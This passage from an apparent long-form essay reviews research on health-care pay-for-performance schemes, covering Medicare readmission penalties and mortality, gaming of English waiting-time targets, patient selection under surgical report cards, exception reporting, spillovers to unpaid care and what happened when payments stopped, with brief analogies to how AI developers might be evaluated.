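If hospitals refused to readmit people who needed treatment, some of those people may have died. In 2017, the cardiologists Ankur Gupta (not the economist), Gregg Fonarow and colleagues reported on heart failure patients at hospitals that contribute to a national registry. According to the medical news site MDedge, the patients' risk-adjusted readmission rate fell from 20.0% before the program to 18.4% once penalties were in force, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%.

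Khera and colleagues objected that hospitals join this registry voluntarily, so its patients may not be typical. Two teams then studied the same question in national Medicare records and reached different conclusions.

*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries* (Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues, 2018) divided the decade from April 2005 into four 30-month periods, two before the program was announced and two after. The table shows how much the rate of death within 30 days of discharge changed from each period to the next, in percentage points.

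| Condition | Before the program | After the announcement | After penalties began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | +0.27 | +0.49 | +0.52 |
| Pneumonia | +0.04 | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| Heart attack | +0.18 | −0.08 | +0.15 |

Heart failure deaths were already rising and then rose faster, while pneumonia deaths had been stable and began to rise. Changyu Shen, one of the researchers, said in IDSE's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Associated With Higher Mortality* (2018) that if the program was responsible, it may have led to 10,000 additional deaths over five years.

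The strongest evidence for a link is that deaths increased mainly among patients who had not been readmitted, which is what we would expect if hospitals were keeping out people who needed care. Wadhera and colleagues also note that the incentive to reduce readmissions was up to 10 to 15 times as large as Medicare's incentives to reduce deaths. To check whether the increase came from more people choosing to die in hospice care, they left those patients out and found a similar pattern. They could not rule out that hospitals were admitting only the sickest patients, or that more patients were declining treatment to prolong life.

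Khera and colleagues measured deaths month by month and reported that deaths after discharge began rising in 2007 for heart failure and in 2006 for pneumonia, years before the program existed. They saw no significant change in the rate of increase when CMS announced the program or imposed penalties. Readmissions, however, began to fall sharply in 2010.

They also think some patients who would have died in the hospital died after discharge instead. Between 2006 and 2014, the share of pneumonia patients who died in the hospital fell from 5.3% to 4.0%, while the share who died in the month after discharge rose from 7.6% to 8.6%. The combined figure stayed at about 13.2%. For heart failure, the combined figure rose from 12.7% to 13.6%, although it fell after risk adjustment. Wadhera's team likewise found no significant link between the start of penalties and deaths within 45 days of admission,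 a measure that includes deaths in the hospital.

For heart failure, the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Khera and colleagues estimated that deaths after discharge rose by 0.004 points a month before the announcement and by 0.010 points a month after it. They could not distinguish this change from chance, but their plausible range for it extends to an extra 0.015 points a month. Over 30 months, that would put average deaths about 0.22 points above the earlier trend, which is what Wadhera and colleagues found. A harm of that size is near the upper end of Khera's plausible range, so Khera's data don't show that the program was harmless for these patients.

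The findings on pneumonia really conflict, because Khera's range does not include the increase that Wadhera and colleagues found. The two teams also differ about the years before the program. Khera and colleagues found that pneumonia deaths were already rising steadily, but Wadhera and colleagues found almost no increase in those years, which makes any later increase look new.

A later study, *Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older*, compared deaths under the penalties with a projection from earlier years. Pneumonia deaths were about as projected. Heart failure deaths were 0.67 percentage points above the projection among white patients and not significantly above it among Black patients. But heart failure readmissions fell more among Black patients, so if avoided readmissions were causing the deaths, one would expect the larger excess among Black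 patients.

According to Healthcare Dive, Fonarow argued in an editorial that Wadhera's results raise doubts about basing penalties on readmissions. That is reasonable even if the program caused no deaths, since a payer should not have to wonder whether it did. But the evidence of harm is fairly weak for pneumonia and unsettled for heart failure. For heart attacks, both the economist Gupta and Wadhera's team found signs of fewer deaths.

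### Gaming under other schemes

Li and Evans (2022), in *Incentivizing performance in health care*, reviewed 41 papers on the unintended effects of targets, rankings and payments. They separate misrepresentation, where staff alter the data, from gaming in a narrower sense, where staff alter their behavior to look better. Both were among the problems the papers mentioned most often. But most of these papers were interview studies, literature reviews or discussions, so they can't show how common gaming is. Li and Evans also analyzed interviews with 147 people involved in a performance scheme for cancer and kidney care in Ontario. The more prominent complaints there were paperwork, low morale and measures that ignored local circumstances.

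England's health service provides some of the clearest cases of gaming. In the early 2000s, the government set waiting-time targets and published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and managers with bad ratings could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes the results. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Some recorded many arrivals just under eight minutes and very few just over. Inspectors found that staff in about a third of services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit. Services also differed in when they started the clock and which calls they classed as life-threatening.

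In 2001, the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists for operations, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records.

American nursing homes could game their ratings even more easily, because for years they supplied much of the data for Medicare's public star ratings, including their staffing levels and how their residents were doing. In 2020, Prachi Sanghavi and colleagues checked the homes' reports of falls against hospital claims. The homes had reported only 57.5% of the falls that led to a resident being admitted to hospital with a serious injury. Some of the omissions may have been careless, but unreported falls make a home look safer than it is, whatever the reason. An AI developer that runs its own safety tests has a similar opportunity to underreport problems.

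CMS dealt with part of this problem in 2018, when it began taking staffing figures from payroll records. A home can still falsify its payroll, but this is harder and carries its own legal risks.

Gaming can be hard to separate from effort in dialysis. Medicare can cut a dialysis clinic's payments by up to 2% for poor scores, and one of the measures is bloodstream infections, which clinics report themselves. A clinic can reduce real infections by moving patients from catheters, which let in bacteria, to safer ways of reaching the bloodstream. But an infection counts only after a positive blood test, so a clinic that tests less often will also report fewer infections. A payer would need to check whether hospital admissions for bloodstream infection also fell, as they should if care improved but not if the clinic only tested less.

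### A target that was gamed and still saved lives

From 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, transfer or send home 98% of patients within four hours. Bevan and Hood report that some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, because the clock started only when the patient came in. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96% of patients left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had.

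Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the same target in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018). They found a large spike in patients leaving the department just before the four-hour mark. They estimated that the target shortened these patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths within 30 days by 14%.

The target also distorted treatment. Doctors ordered more tests and admitted more patients, apparently because moving someone to a ward ended the measured wait. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye compared patients of different severity and hospitals with different levels of crowding, and concluded that shorter waits were a more likely reason for the fall in deaths than the extra admissions.

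The estimate depends on reconstructing what would have happened without the target, since every English hospital was subject to it. Still, it is a serious argument against treating evidence of gaming as proof of failure. Delays in an emergency department can themselves do harm, so even a hospital that cares only about meeting the target may help patients by reducing them. Readmissions are different because patients sometimes need them. Gaming is probably less damaging when the easiest honest way to raise the score also helps patients.

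### What exposed the gaming

Every one of these discoveries drew on information beyond the scores. In most cases, researchers had data that the provider had not produced for scoring. Hospital claims revealed falls that nursing homes had not reported, and patients contradicted the waiting times that emergency departments reported. Outpatient bills, which hospitals sent in order to be paid, revealed the observation stays.

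A spike at a threshold is another useful sign, and an inspector can find one without outside data. But the inspector can't tell from the spike alone whether staff falsified records or made a late burst of real effort. Data from the ambulance services and the emergency departments both had spikes, and many emergency department patients really did leave sooner.

Auditors can settle that by checking individual records, as they did with English waiting lists and the Rwandan clinics. Audits work best against false entries and do much less against a hospital that changes its behavior and records it truthfully. An observation stay is a legitimate classification, so an auditor who checked every bill might find nothing wrong.

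The remaining check is to track an outcome that the payer doesn't reward, such as deaths in a program that pays for fewer readmissions. This can reveal harm that nobody thought to look for in the records. However, the dispute over heart failure shows how slow and uncertain the check can be, even with millions of patients and an outcome as easy to count as death.

A payer may not correct a weakness in a measure even after researchers find it. In 2019, Wadhera and colleagues suggested counting every return to the hospital, including emergency visits and observation stays. Six years later, *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues, 2025) noted that CMS still counted only inpatient readmissions.

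## Selection of patients and of winning hospitals

A hospital can raise its score without improving care or falsifying records by changing which patients the score covers. Surgeons may turn away patients who are likely to die, or doctors may treat everyone but leave some patients out of the calculation. Scores across a whole program may be high only because good hospitals joined, and the hospitals that win bonuses may simply have healthier patients. AI developers would similarly choose whether to join a scheme and which model to submit for testing.

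### How equally good hospitals get different scores

Risk adjustment should make selection pointless, because a hospital that takes sicker patients also has more expected deaths. But it can correct only for recorded differences between patients. Suppose two hospitals each perform 200 heart operations a year on patients with the same recorded diagnoses. Surgeons can see whether a patient's disease is mild or severe, but this isn't recorded. At both hospitals, 2% of patients with mild disease and 10% of those with severe disease die.

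| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 150 | 50 |
| Severe cases | 50 | 150 |
| Actual deaths | 8 | 16 |
| Expected deaths | 12 | 12 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 4% | 8% |

The average death rate across both hospitals is 6%, so each has 12 expected deaths. Hospital B looks twice as deadly as Hospital A, although a given patient would have the same chance of survival at either.

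If Hospital B turned away 100 of its severe cases, it would have 6 deaths among its remaining 100 patients, and its adjusted rate would fall from 8% to 6%. Its surgeons would be no better, and 100 very sick people would have to find another hospital or go without surgery.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients even if risk adjustment were right on average. Good and bad surgeons probably differ most on difficult cases, so a weak surgeon can hide a lack of skill by taking easy ones. Results for sick patients also vary more, and a surgeon may fear that a few unlucky deaths will ruin their reputation.

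### Heart surgery report cards

Much of the evidence about turning patients away comes from report cards, which are published scores with no payment attached. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery in December 1990 and added individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. In one survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had responded to report cards by accepting only healthier candidates for a bypass. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

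Early studies of New York found that deaths after bypass surgery fell sharply once the state published the scores. But the studies counted only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the sickest patients, the death rate among those they operate on falls even if nobody's care improves.

Dranove and colleagues therefore studied about 1.8 million elderly Medicare patients who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can usually choose whether to perform a bypass, but a heart attack is an emergency, so report cards are unlikely to change who arrives at the hospital. They measured how sick patients were by their hospital use in the previous year, and used difference-in-differences to compare New York and Pennsylvania with other states.

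Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% healthier on this measure relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all of the increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before.

Patients who had been in hospital the year before did worse. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and their repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points, from a base of 5.5%. Their death rate also rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the change was not significant in another. Healthier patients gained little, and hospital spending rose by about 4%. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which was probably good.

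When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had a bypass, as earlier researchers had done, deaths within a year appeared to fall by about one percentage point. The report cards therefore look like a success in that group, but a failure once the analysis includes everyone who might have needed surgery.

The harm to sicker patients is hard to explain fully. In the main analysis, their chance of a bypass hardly changed, and their chance of angioplasty, in which a doctor widens the blocked artery with a balloon, fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. Even if every missed angioplasty had led to a readmission for heart failure, this would not account for the whole 2-point increase in those readmissions. Dranove and colleagues suggest that hospitals became slower and more cautious with very sick patients in general. Something else may also have changed in the two states, although the harm still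 appeared when they were compared only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey. The researchers also warn that their data cover at most four years of report cards, and that the benefits may take longer to arrive.

Chen and Meinecke (2012), in *Do Healthcare Report Cards Cause Providers to Select Patients and Raise Quality*, found no sign that hospitals selected patients. They studied Pennsylvania in the first three years of the 1990s, when future report cards already gave hospitals a reason to select patients but patients could not yet see any results. Any change in who had surgery at which hospital should therefore have come from the hospitals. The report cards reduced the death rate among bypass patients by only 0.05 percentage points. Healthier patients and better surgery would both lower the death rate, so their effects could not have cancelled out, and Chen and Meinecke conclude that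 neither occurred.

This narrows the earlier finding more than it refutes it. Dranove and colleagues dated the effect in Pennsylvania from 1993, when surgeons' scores were already public, and surgeons may have worried much less about their scores before the public could read them.

Selection may also depend on how patients reach a surgeon. In the theoretical model of *Why are health care report cards so bad (good)?* (Chen 2011), report cards reveal quality without causing selection as long as all providers receive the same mix of patients. If other doctors refer the hardest cases to the best surgeon, that surgeon may have to refuse some of them to avoid looking worse than the rest. Teaching hospitals in New York and Pennsylvania don't seem to have turned away hard cases, since the bypass patients they treated were about as sick as those they treated before report cards.

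### Leaving patients out of the score

Under Britain's Quality and Outcomes Framework, a practice can treat a patient but leave them out of its score, which is known as exception reporting. The nine permitted grounds include terminal illness, an allergy to the drug, refusal of treatment and failure to attend after three invitations. Without such a rule, a doctor could lose money for not prescribing cholesterol drugs to someone dying of cancer.

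In 2005/06, practices could earn up to 19 points for controlling blood pressure in patients with heart disease. They earned nothing if they controlled it in 25% of patients or fewer, and all 19 points at 70%. A practice that controlled it in 63 of 100 patients would earn 16 points. If it excluded 10 of the other 37, its rate would rise to 63 out of 90, or 70%, and it would earn all 19. It would gain those three points whether it excluded the 10 patients because they were too frail for treatment or because the doctor wanted the money.

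Practices did not exclude many patients at first. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* reports a median exclusion rate of 5.3% in 2005/06 and estimates that exclusions cost 1.5% of the program's budget. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma's *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (2008) reports that rates in Scotland ranged from 0.7% for advising smokers with high blood pressure to quit to 27.6% for giving beta-blockers to people with heart disease. Honest use would produce roughly this pattern, because many patients can't take beta-blockers but almost anyone can receive advice.

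Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2016), in *Associations between exemption and survival outcomes in the UK's primary care pay-for-performance*, examined individual records from 644 practices. In a typical year, nearly a fifth of patients with one of 16 conditions had at least one exclusion, not counting exclusions for administrative reasons such as recent registration. This figure is higher than 5.3% partly because it includes every patient whom a practice excluded from at least one target, even those who went on to meet it.

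Excluded patients were older, had more illnesses and tended to live in poorer areas. After adjustment for such differences, patients whom doctors excluded on medical grounds had a 37% higher risk of dying in the following year than patients who weren't excluded, and those excluded because they had refused care had a 20% higher risk. Doctors are supposed to exclude people who are frail or close to death, so the higher risk doesn't show that exclusion led to neglect. Excluded patients also often still received care, and in diabetes 48% of them met the standard.

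Gravelle and colleagues tested for abuse using the upper threshold, because only practices below it gain from excluding another patient. Exclusions can themselves lift a practice over the threshold, which would make a same-year comparison misleading, so the researchers grouped 916 Scottish practices by where they had stood on each indicator the year before.

When a practice had been below the threshold, it excluded 8.55% of patients the next year. Gravelle and colleagues estimated that it would have excluded 7.25% if it had been above the threshold. By that estimate, the incentive caused about 15% of these exclusions, although the paper's abstract gives a lower figure, about 11%. Only a quarter of the cases were below the threshold, so the effect on the overall exclusion rate was much smaller.

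Practices with difficult patients may have both lower scores and more valid exclusions, which would produce the same pattern. Gravelle and colleagues therefore compared different indicators within the same practice, and the effect was about half as large but still clear. However, a practice that narrowly misses a target has a good reason to search its records for valid exclusions it had overlooked, and this comparison can't distinguish such searches from cheating.

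Most practices were also not trying to earn the most money for the least work. Those above the threshold could have treated 11.8% fewer patients without losing money.

### Which providers join and which ones lose

Premier's hospitals volunteered, and family doctors can leave the British framework. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) and impact* describes an area where most practices left for an alternative scheme. Those that left tended to exclude fewer patients than those that stayed, and the difference in scores shrank once the researchers took exclusions into account. Some of the apparent advantage of the practices that stayed therefore came from excluding more patients.

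In a compulsory program, hospitals can't choose whether to join, but their patients' circumstances still affect which of them lose money. Someone who lives alone in bad housing is more likely to return to hospital, however good the care was. Medicare's original readmissions penalty made no allowance for poverty. *Association of the New Peer Group–Stratified Method With the Reclassification of Penalty* (McCarthy, Vaduganathan and colleagues, 2019) calculates that in fiscal year 2019 the original method would have penalized 91.6% of the fifth of hospitals with the most poor patients, compared with 75.9% of the others.

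The Hospital-Acquired Condition program also penalizes hospitals with many poor patients more often than other hospitals. *Association of Stratification by Proportion of Patients Dually Enrolled in Medicare* notes that this may be because these hospitals' patients are sicker in ways nobody measures, rather than because their care is worse.

*Readmissions performance and penalty experience of safety-net hospitals under Medicare's Hospital Readmissions* finds that readmissions for heart attack and heart failure fell about as much at safety-net hospitals as at other hospitals, and readmissions for pneumonia fell slightly more. But the readmissions penalty compares hospitals with the average, so a hospital that starts with above-average readmissions and improves at the same pace as the rest keeps paying it.

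Bao and Bardhan (2025), in *Hospital productivity and value in pay-for-performance healthcare programs*, found a similar gap in national data from 2008 to 2019. Average productivity and value for money improved after Medicare's programs began, but a large proportion of lagging hospitals did not catch up with the best. In the Premier demonstration, by contrast, the lowest scorers improved most, though the best hospitals there had little room to improve. Bao and Bardhan's results don't show that the payments held the weaker hospitals back, but they give little support to the hope that penalties would make those hospitals catch up.

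### Medicare's peer groups

In 2016, Congress told Medicare to account for poverty in the readmissions penalty. Since fiscal year 2019, CMS has divided hospitals into five equal groups according to the share of stays by patients who qualify for both Medicare and Medicaid. It compares each hospital with the median of its own group instead of the national average.

McCarthy and colleagues found that this lowered the share of penalized hospitals from 91.6% to 77.6% in the group that treated the most poor patients, and from 75.9% to 74.4% among the rest. The gap between the two groups shrank from 15.7 to 3.2 percentage points.

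The amounts were small. One study, summarized by Healthcare Dive, estimated that hospitals with more poor patients would together pay $22.4 million less, and those with fewer would pay $12.3 million more. *Three-Year Impact Of Stratification In The Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Shashikumar, Waken and colleagues, 2022) found that average penalties at the hospitals with the most poor patients fell by 0.09 percentage points. At that rate, a hospital with $50 million in annual Medicare payments would save $45,000 a year.

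Hospitals in the same peer group can also be quite different. Aswani and Roberts (2023), in *Social risk adjustment in the hospital readmission reduction program*, found that the share of patients on Medicaid differed by as much as 69 percentage points between hospitals in the same group. Between 2019 and 2020, 8.8% of hospitals changed groups. Those that moved to a group with fewer poor patients had higher penalties than hospitals that stayed in theirs, but changes in penalties did not match changes in readmissions. States also set different income limits for Medicaid, so two hospitals with equally poor patients can be in different groups.

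Besides poverty, the formula misses differences in health that diagnosis records don't show. More than half of Medicare's members now belong to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage. These members tend to be healthier than people in traditional Medicare, partly in ways the records miss. For the penalties of fiscal years 2019 to 2022, CMS counted only traditional Medicare patients. A hospital in an area where many healthy people had joined private plans was therefore judged on a sicker group, although it had not turned anyone away.

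*Hospital Readmission Reduction Program Penalties for Hospitals With High Medicare Advantage Penetration* (Chopra, Ryan and Hoffman, 2026) estimated that correcting for this would shift $284–297 million in penalties between hospitals each year. That is more than half of all penalties, and about four times as much as introducing peer groups shifted. Peer groups did not reduce the problem, because a hospital's share of poor patients is only weakly related to how many of its patients have private plans.

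Chopra and colleagues can't observe the hidden illness, so they infer it from the share of patients in private plans. They adjust for several features of hospitals and counties, but if hospitals with many patients in these plans are also worse at preventing readmissions, they would be correcting for some bad care as if it were hidden illness.

### Too little adjustment or too much

Any adjustment for differences between patients risks excusing bad care. Suppose the average readmission rate is 20% nationally but 24% at hospitals with many poor patients, and that half of the 4-point gap comes from patients' lives outside the hospital and half from worse care. If the payer compares a typical one of these hospitals with the national average, it penalizes the hospital for all 4 points, including 2 that the hospital could not have prevented. Comparing it only with similar hospitals removes the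 whole penalty and excuses 2 points of bad care. The payer should penalize the hospital for 2 points, but it can't tell from the 24% rate how much of the gap comes from worse care.

Adjusting hospitals' scores too little or too much for patients' poverty can hurt poor patients. Too little adjustment takes money from the hospitals that treat them and gives other hospitals a reason to avoid them, while too much removes the pressure to improve care where it is worst.

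A payer can reduce the problem by collecting better data on patients. *Assessing Hospital Surgical Quality* (Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) matched each surgical patient at a hospital with 10 similar patients at typical hospitals and 10 at well-resourced ones. The matching used 200 characteristics, including the operation, other illnesses and neighborhood poverty. At five of the 20 largest hospitals in Pennsylvania, patients died significantly more often than their matches, and at two they died significantly less often.

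Silber and colleagues also compared each hospital with others that had similar staffing, size and equipment, but they did not use this comparison to grade it. A shortage of nurses may explain why more patients died at a hospital, but patients would still be safer somewhere else. A report card can show both the grade and the explanation, but a payer has to decide whether a hospital should lose money for being short of nurses.

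## Effects on care that was not paid for, and after payment stopped

Spillovers are a payment scheme's effects on patients or tasks it doesn't target. The scheme's own scores don't measure them, so researchers need other data. Some search medical records for care that guidelines recommend but the scheme doesn't pay for. Others count deaths among patients whose illnesses the scheme leaves out. Neither method can detect unrecorded problems such as rushed explanations, so both may understate the harm.

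### Unpaid work in general practice

*Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) examined whether family doctors had neglected work that the Quality and Outcomes Framework did not pay for. The study used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices. From 428 published indicators of good care, it kept 42 that could be measured consistently from the records over the whole period. The framework paid for 23 of these. The other 19 included testing the blood sugar of patients with high blood pressure and not prescribing antibiotics for coughs and colds.

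The framework began everywhere at once, so the researchers had no practices outside it for comparison. Instead, they projected each indicator's trend from the three years up to 2002–03 and compared the projection with what happened. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Type of work | First year of payment | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and measurements, paid | +14.5 | +3.9 |
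| Tests and measurements, unpaid | +0.3 | −5.6 |
| Prescribing and vaccination, paid | +4.3 | +2.9 |
| Prescribing and vaccination, unpaid | −0.9 | −1.7 |

Both shortfalls in unpaid care were statistically significant by the third year. But unpaid care was still improving, though more slowly than projected. For example, the share of patients with high blood pressure who had a blood sugar test on record rose from 25% to 46% in the two years to 2002–03. It was projected to reach 91% in 2006–07, but the actual figure was 78%.

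Some of that slowdown would probably have happened anyway, because the last patients are usually the hardest to reach. Doran and colleagues tested their method by using the first two years to predict the third. The prediction was close, but predicting four years ahead is much harder. Six of the 23 paid indicators were also significantly below their projections by the third year, which suggests that some projections were too high.

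The timing also fits poorly with the idea that paid work displaced unpaid work. Paid work rose most above its trend in the first year, when unpaid work stayed on its own trend. Doran and colleagues suggest that practices came to focus on patients who earned them money. Practice software also displayed reminders about paid tasks during appointments.

The effect varied a lot between tasks. Drug treatment for osteoporosis ended 12.8 points below its projection, while weighing patients with osteoarthritis ended 11.6 points above. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviews other studies in which practices that earned money for recording risk factors or giving smoking advice in one group of patients sometimes did more of the same for patients who earned them nothing. However, patients reported slightly worse continuity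 of care after the framework began.

### Nursing homes and medical groups

The American evidence of harm comes from a policy without payments. Under the Nursing Home Quality Initiative, the government published nursing homes' results on some aspects of care but not others. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Lu, 2012) found that scores improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Homes did not seem to cut spending on quality, so they probably moved effort from the unpublished aspects of care to the published ones.

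Nursing homes reported much of their own data, so some of the improvement on published measures may have come from more flattering reporting. That would not explain why the unpublished measures got worse, since homes had no new reason to make those look bad.

In a companion paper, *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu found that nonprofit homes shifted their efforts as much as for-profit homes did. A charitable mission evidently didn't protect the care whose quality wasn't published, which is relevant to AI developers that describe themselves as mission-driven.

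Other schemes have had little effect on either rewarded or unrewarded work. A 2010 study of California medical groups by Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal found that a large pay-for-performance program neither greatly improved quality nor notably disrupted care. This is only weak evidence that payment is harmless, because a bonus that barely changes the work it rewards is unlikely to displace other work.

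### How Advancing Quality affected other patients

Britteon and colleagues studied 3.7 million emergency patients in England with 50 conditions that Advancing Quality did not target. After the scheme began, these patients' death rate in the north-west rose by 0.22 percentage points relative to the rest of the country, from a base of 6.5%. The increase was not statistically significant, but Britteon and colleagues think that, if real, it was large enough to offset the lives the scheme seemed to save among targeted patients.

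An average like this can hide harm to some patients and benefit to others, so Britteon and colleagues linked each patient to the doctor in charge and counted how many targeted patients that doctor treated. If the hospital had moved equipment or staff to targeted patients, other patients would be harmed even if their doctor treated no targeted patients. If doctors had moved their own time, the harm would be greatest among patients whose doctors treated many targeted patients. If doctors had learned from the scheme, their other patients would benefit.

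| Possible mechanism | What the study found |
|---|---|
| Hospitals send untargeted patients to different doctors or departments | Adjusting for this removes about two-thirds of the overall rise in deaths |
| Hospitals divert shared resources | Deaths rise by 0.32 points where neither the doctor nor close colleagues treat targeted patients |
| Doctors divert time, or learn | Deaths fall by 0.008 points for each targeted patient the doctor treats per quarter |
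| Doctors learn from colleagues | No detectable effect |

Together, the second and third results give a simple formula for a doctor whose colleagues treat no targeted patients:

change in death rate = 0.32 − 0.008 × targeted patients per quarter

The average doctor in the north-west treated 33 targeted patients a quarter, and for that number the formula gives a rise of only about 0.06 points. Above about 40 patients, it gives a fall. Most untargeted patients had doctors who treated few or no targeted patients, so they benefited little.

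The first mechanism seems plausible too. The share of untargeted patients treated by doctors working in their contracted specialty fell from 94% to 89% in the north-west but hardly changed in the rest of England.

The evidence for diverted resources is uncertain because it depends on how targeted patients are measured. When Britteon and colleagues used targeted patients' share of each doctor's caseload instead of their number, the estimated harm to patients of doctors with no targeted patients fell from 0.32 to 0.09 points and was no longer significant. These doctors have zero by either measure, so the two estimates should be similar. The researchers interpret the weaker results as a sign that doctors learn from the number of patients they treat, which may explain the benefit but not the change in the harm.

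The study also has only one year of data from before the scheme. Untargeted patients in the north-west had a lower death rate than those elsewhere at the start, and the rest of England may simply have been catching up.

### What the framework achieved

The Quality and Outcomes Framework did not greatly improve the care it paid for, which makes the possible harm to care it did not pay for more important. Ho and colleagues compared paid indicators with their earlier trends. The median indicator was 6.1 percentage points above its trend one year after payment began, but only 0.7 points above after three years. The initial gains were largest for work that needs a special appointment, such as checking the feet of people with diabetes, and small for results such as blood pressure control.

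The framework may have done somewhat better than this suggests. Other national programs were already improving care quickly, so the trends it was compared with were hard to beat, and some practices were close to 100% and had little room to improve. Doran and colleagues add that most practices passed the top payment thresholds in the first year, after which they had no financial reason to improve further.

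By the third year, emergency admissions for the conditions the framework covered had fallen by about 8% relative to other admissions, though other policies may have contributed. The evidence on deaths is less encouraging. *Long-term evidence for the effect of pay-for-performance in primary care* (Ryan, Krinsky and colleagues, 2016) compared the UK with other rich countries on deaths before age 75 from heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other targeted conditions.

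An ordinary difference-in-differences comparison suggested that the framework prevented 12.8 deaths a year per 100,000 people. But deaths from these conditions had already been falling faster in Britain than elsewhere, so the researchers built a synthetic control from countries including Ireland, the United States and Australia. The estimate then fell to 3.7 deaths prevented per 100,000, with a plausible range from 8.2 fewer deaths to 0.8 more.

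A second way of calculating the uncertainty gives a much wider range, from 23 fewer deaths to 16 more. So the study found no clear benefit but can't rule out a worthwhile one. Deaths from untargeted causes were 11.6 per 100,000 higher than in a separate synthetic comparison for those causes. This might be a sign of neglect, but the difference isn't statistically significant either.

The government spent about £5.86 billion on the payments over seven years. If the estimate of 3.7 is right, the framework prevented roughly 2,000 deaths a year at about £400,000 each, before administrative costs. According to Ho and colleagues, the payments were also meant to help recruit and keep doctors, which low pay was making difficult. They describe the framework as a bargain in which doctors would deliver better care and the government would raise their incomes.

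### When payment ended

In 2014, the framework stopped paying for some indicators in England. *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives* (Minchin, Roland and colleagues, 2018) tracked 12 of them at 2,819 practices, along with six that still earned money. Performance on all 12 fell in the first year, while performance on the six hardly changed. The share of patients with high blood pressure who had lifestyle advice on record fell by 62 percentage points, and the share of patients with an underactive thyroid who had thyroid tests fell by 12 points.

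Laboratory results enter the record automatically, so the fall in recorded thyroid tests means that patients received fewer tests. Advice is recorded only if someone enters it, and a doctor who is no longer paid to record it may still give it. The fall of 62 points in recorded advice could therefore be mostly a change in paperwork.

Scotland provides a better comparison than England's 2014 changes because it abolished the whole framework in 2016, while England kept it. In 2014, English officials chose which indicators to drop, often because they considered them less important, and doctors may have agreed. *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) uses data that Scotland kept collecting for three years.

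| Indicator | How it reaches the record | Change in Scotland after three years, relative to England |
|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 points |
| Foot check in diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 |
| Blood pressure control, six indicators | Staff enter a reading | −10.4 to −18.5 |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes, three indicators | The laboratory result arrives automatically | −2.1 to −5.0 |
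| Aspirin or a similar drug in heart disease | Mostly through electronic prescriptions | −1.4 |

Performance fell less on indicators that depend less on staff entering data. The result for aspirin, the falls of 2 to 4 points in flu vaccination, and the smallest of the blood sugar results could all be due to chance.

Scores for blood pressure control are especially hard to interpret because the framework counts a missing reading as a failure. Suppose 85 of 100 patients have their blood pressure under control and a reading in the correct field. If staff start typing 12 of those readings into free-text notes instead, the score falls from 85% to 73%, although nobody's blood pressure has changed.

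Morales and colleagues conclude that ending the payments probably had a small negative effect on care in Scotland. On the indicators that staff can't easily affect through paperwork, the falls range from almost nothing in Scotland to about 12 points for the English thyroid tests. The larger falls on other indicators probably include a lot of care that staff still gave but stopped recording. They probably also include some care that stopped, since a foot check takes time and a busy practice might no longer do it.

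If practices stopped recording care when the payments ended, they may also have started recording it when the payments began. Some of the framework's early gains would then have come from better recording of care that patients were already getting.

Performance does not always fall after payment stops. An earlier study of eight indicators that the framework had dropped found no decline up to 2012. But practices still had an indirect reason to do most of that work, since they could not earn money for controlling a patient's blood pressure without measuring it. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) also found that scores fell only slightly in the part of London where most practices swapped the framework for another paid scheme.

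The framework stopped paying for some health checks for people with serious mental illness and later started again. *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks* (Matias, Jacobs and Aragón, 2024) found that checks of weight, cholesterol and alcohol use fell immediately when payment stopped and rose immediately when it resumed. Payment clearly affected these checks, but years of it had not made them routine.

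In 2025, NHS England retired 32 of the framework's 76 indicators nationwide, which again left no English practices for comparison. One of Minchin's co-authors had proposed a better method in an interview, *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*. A payer could learn what an incentive was achieving by choosing at random which practices lose it first.

### Whether payment weakens clinicians' motivation

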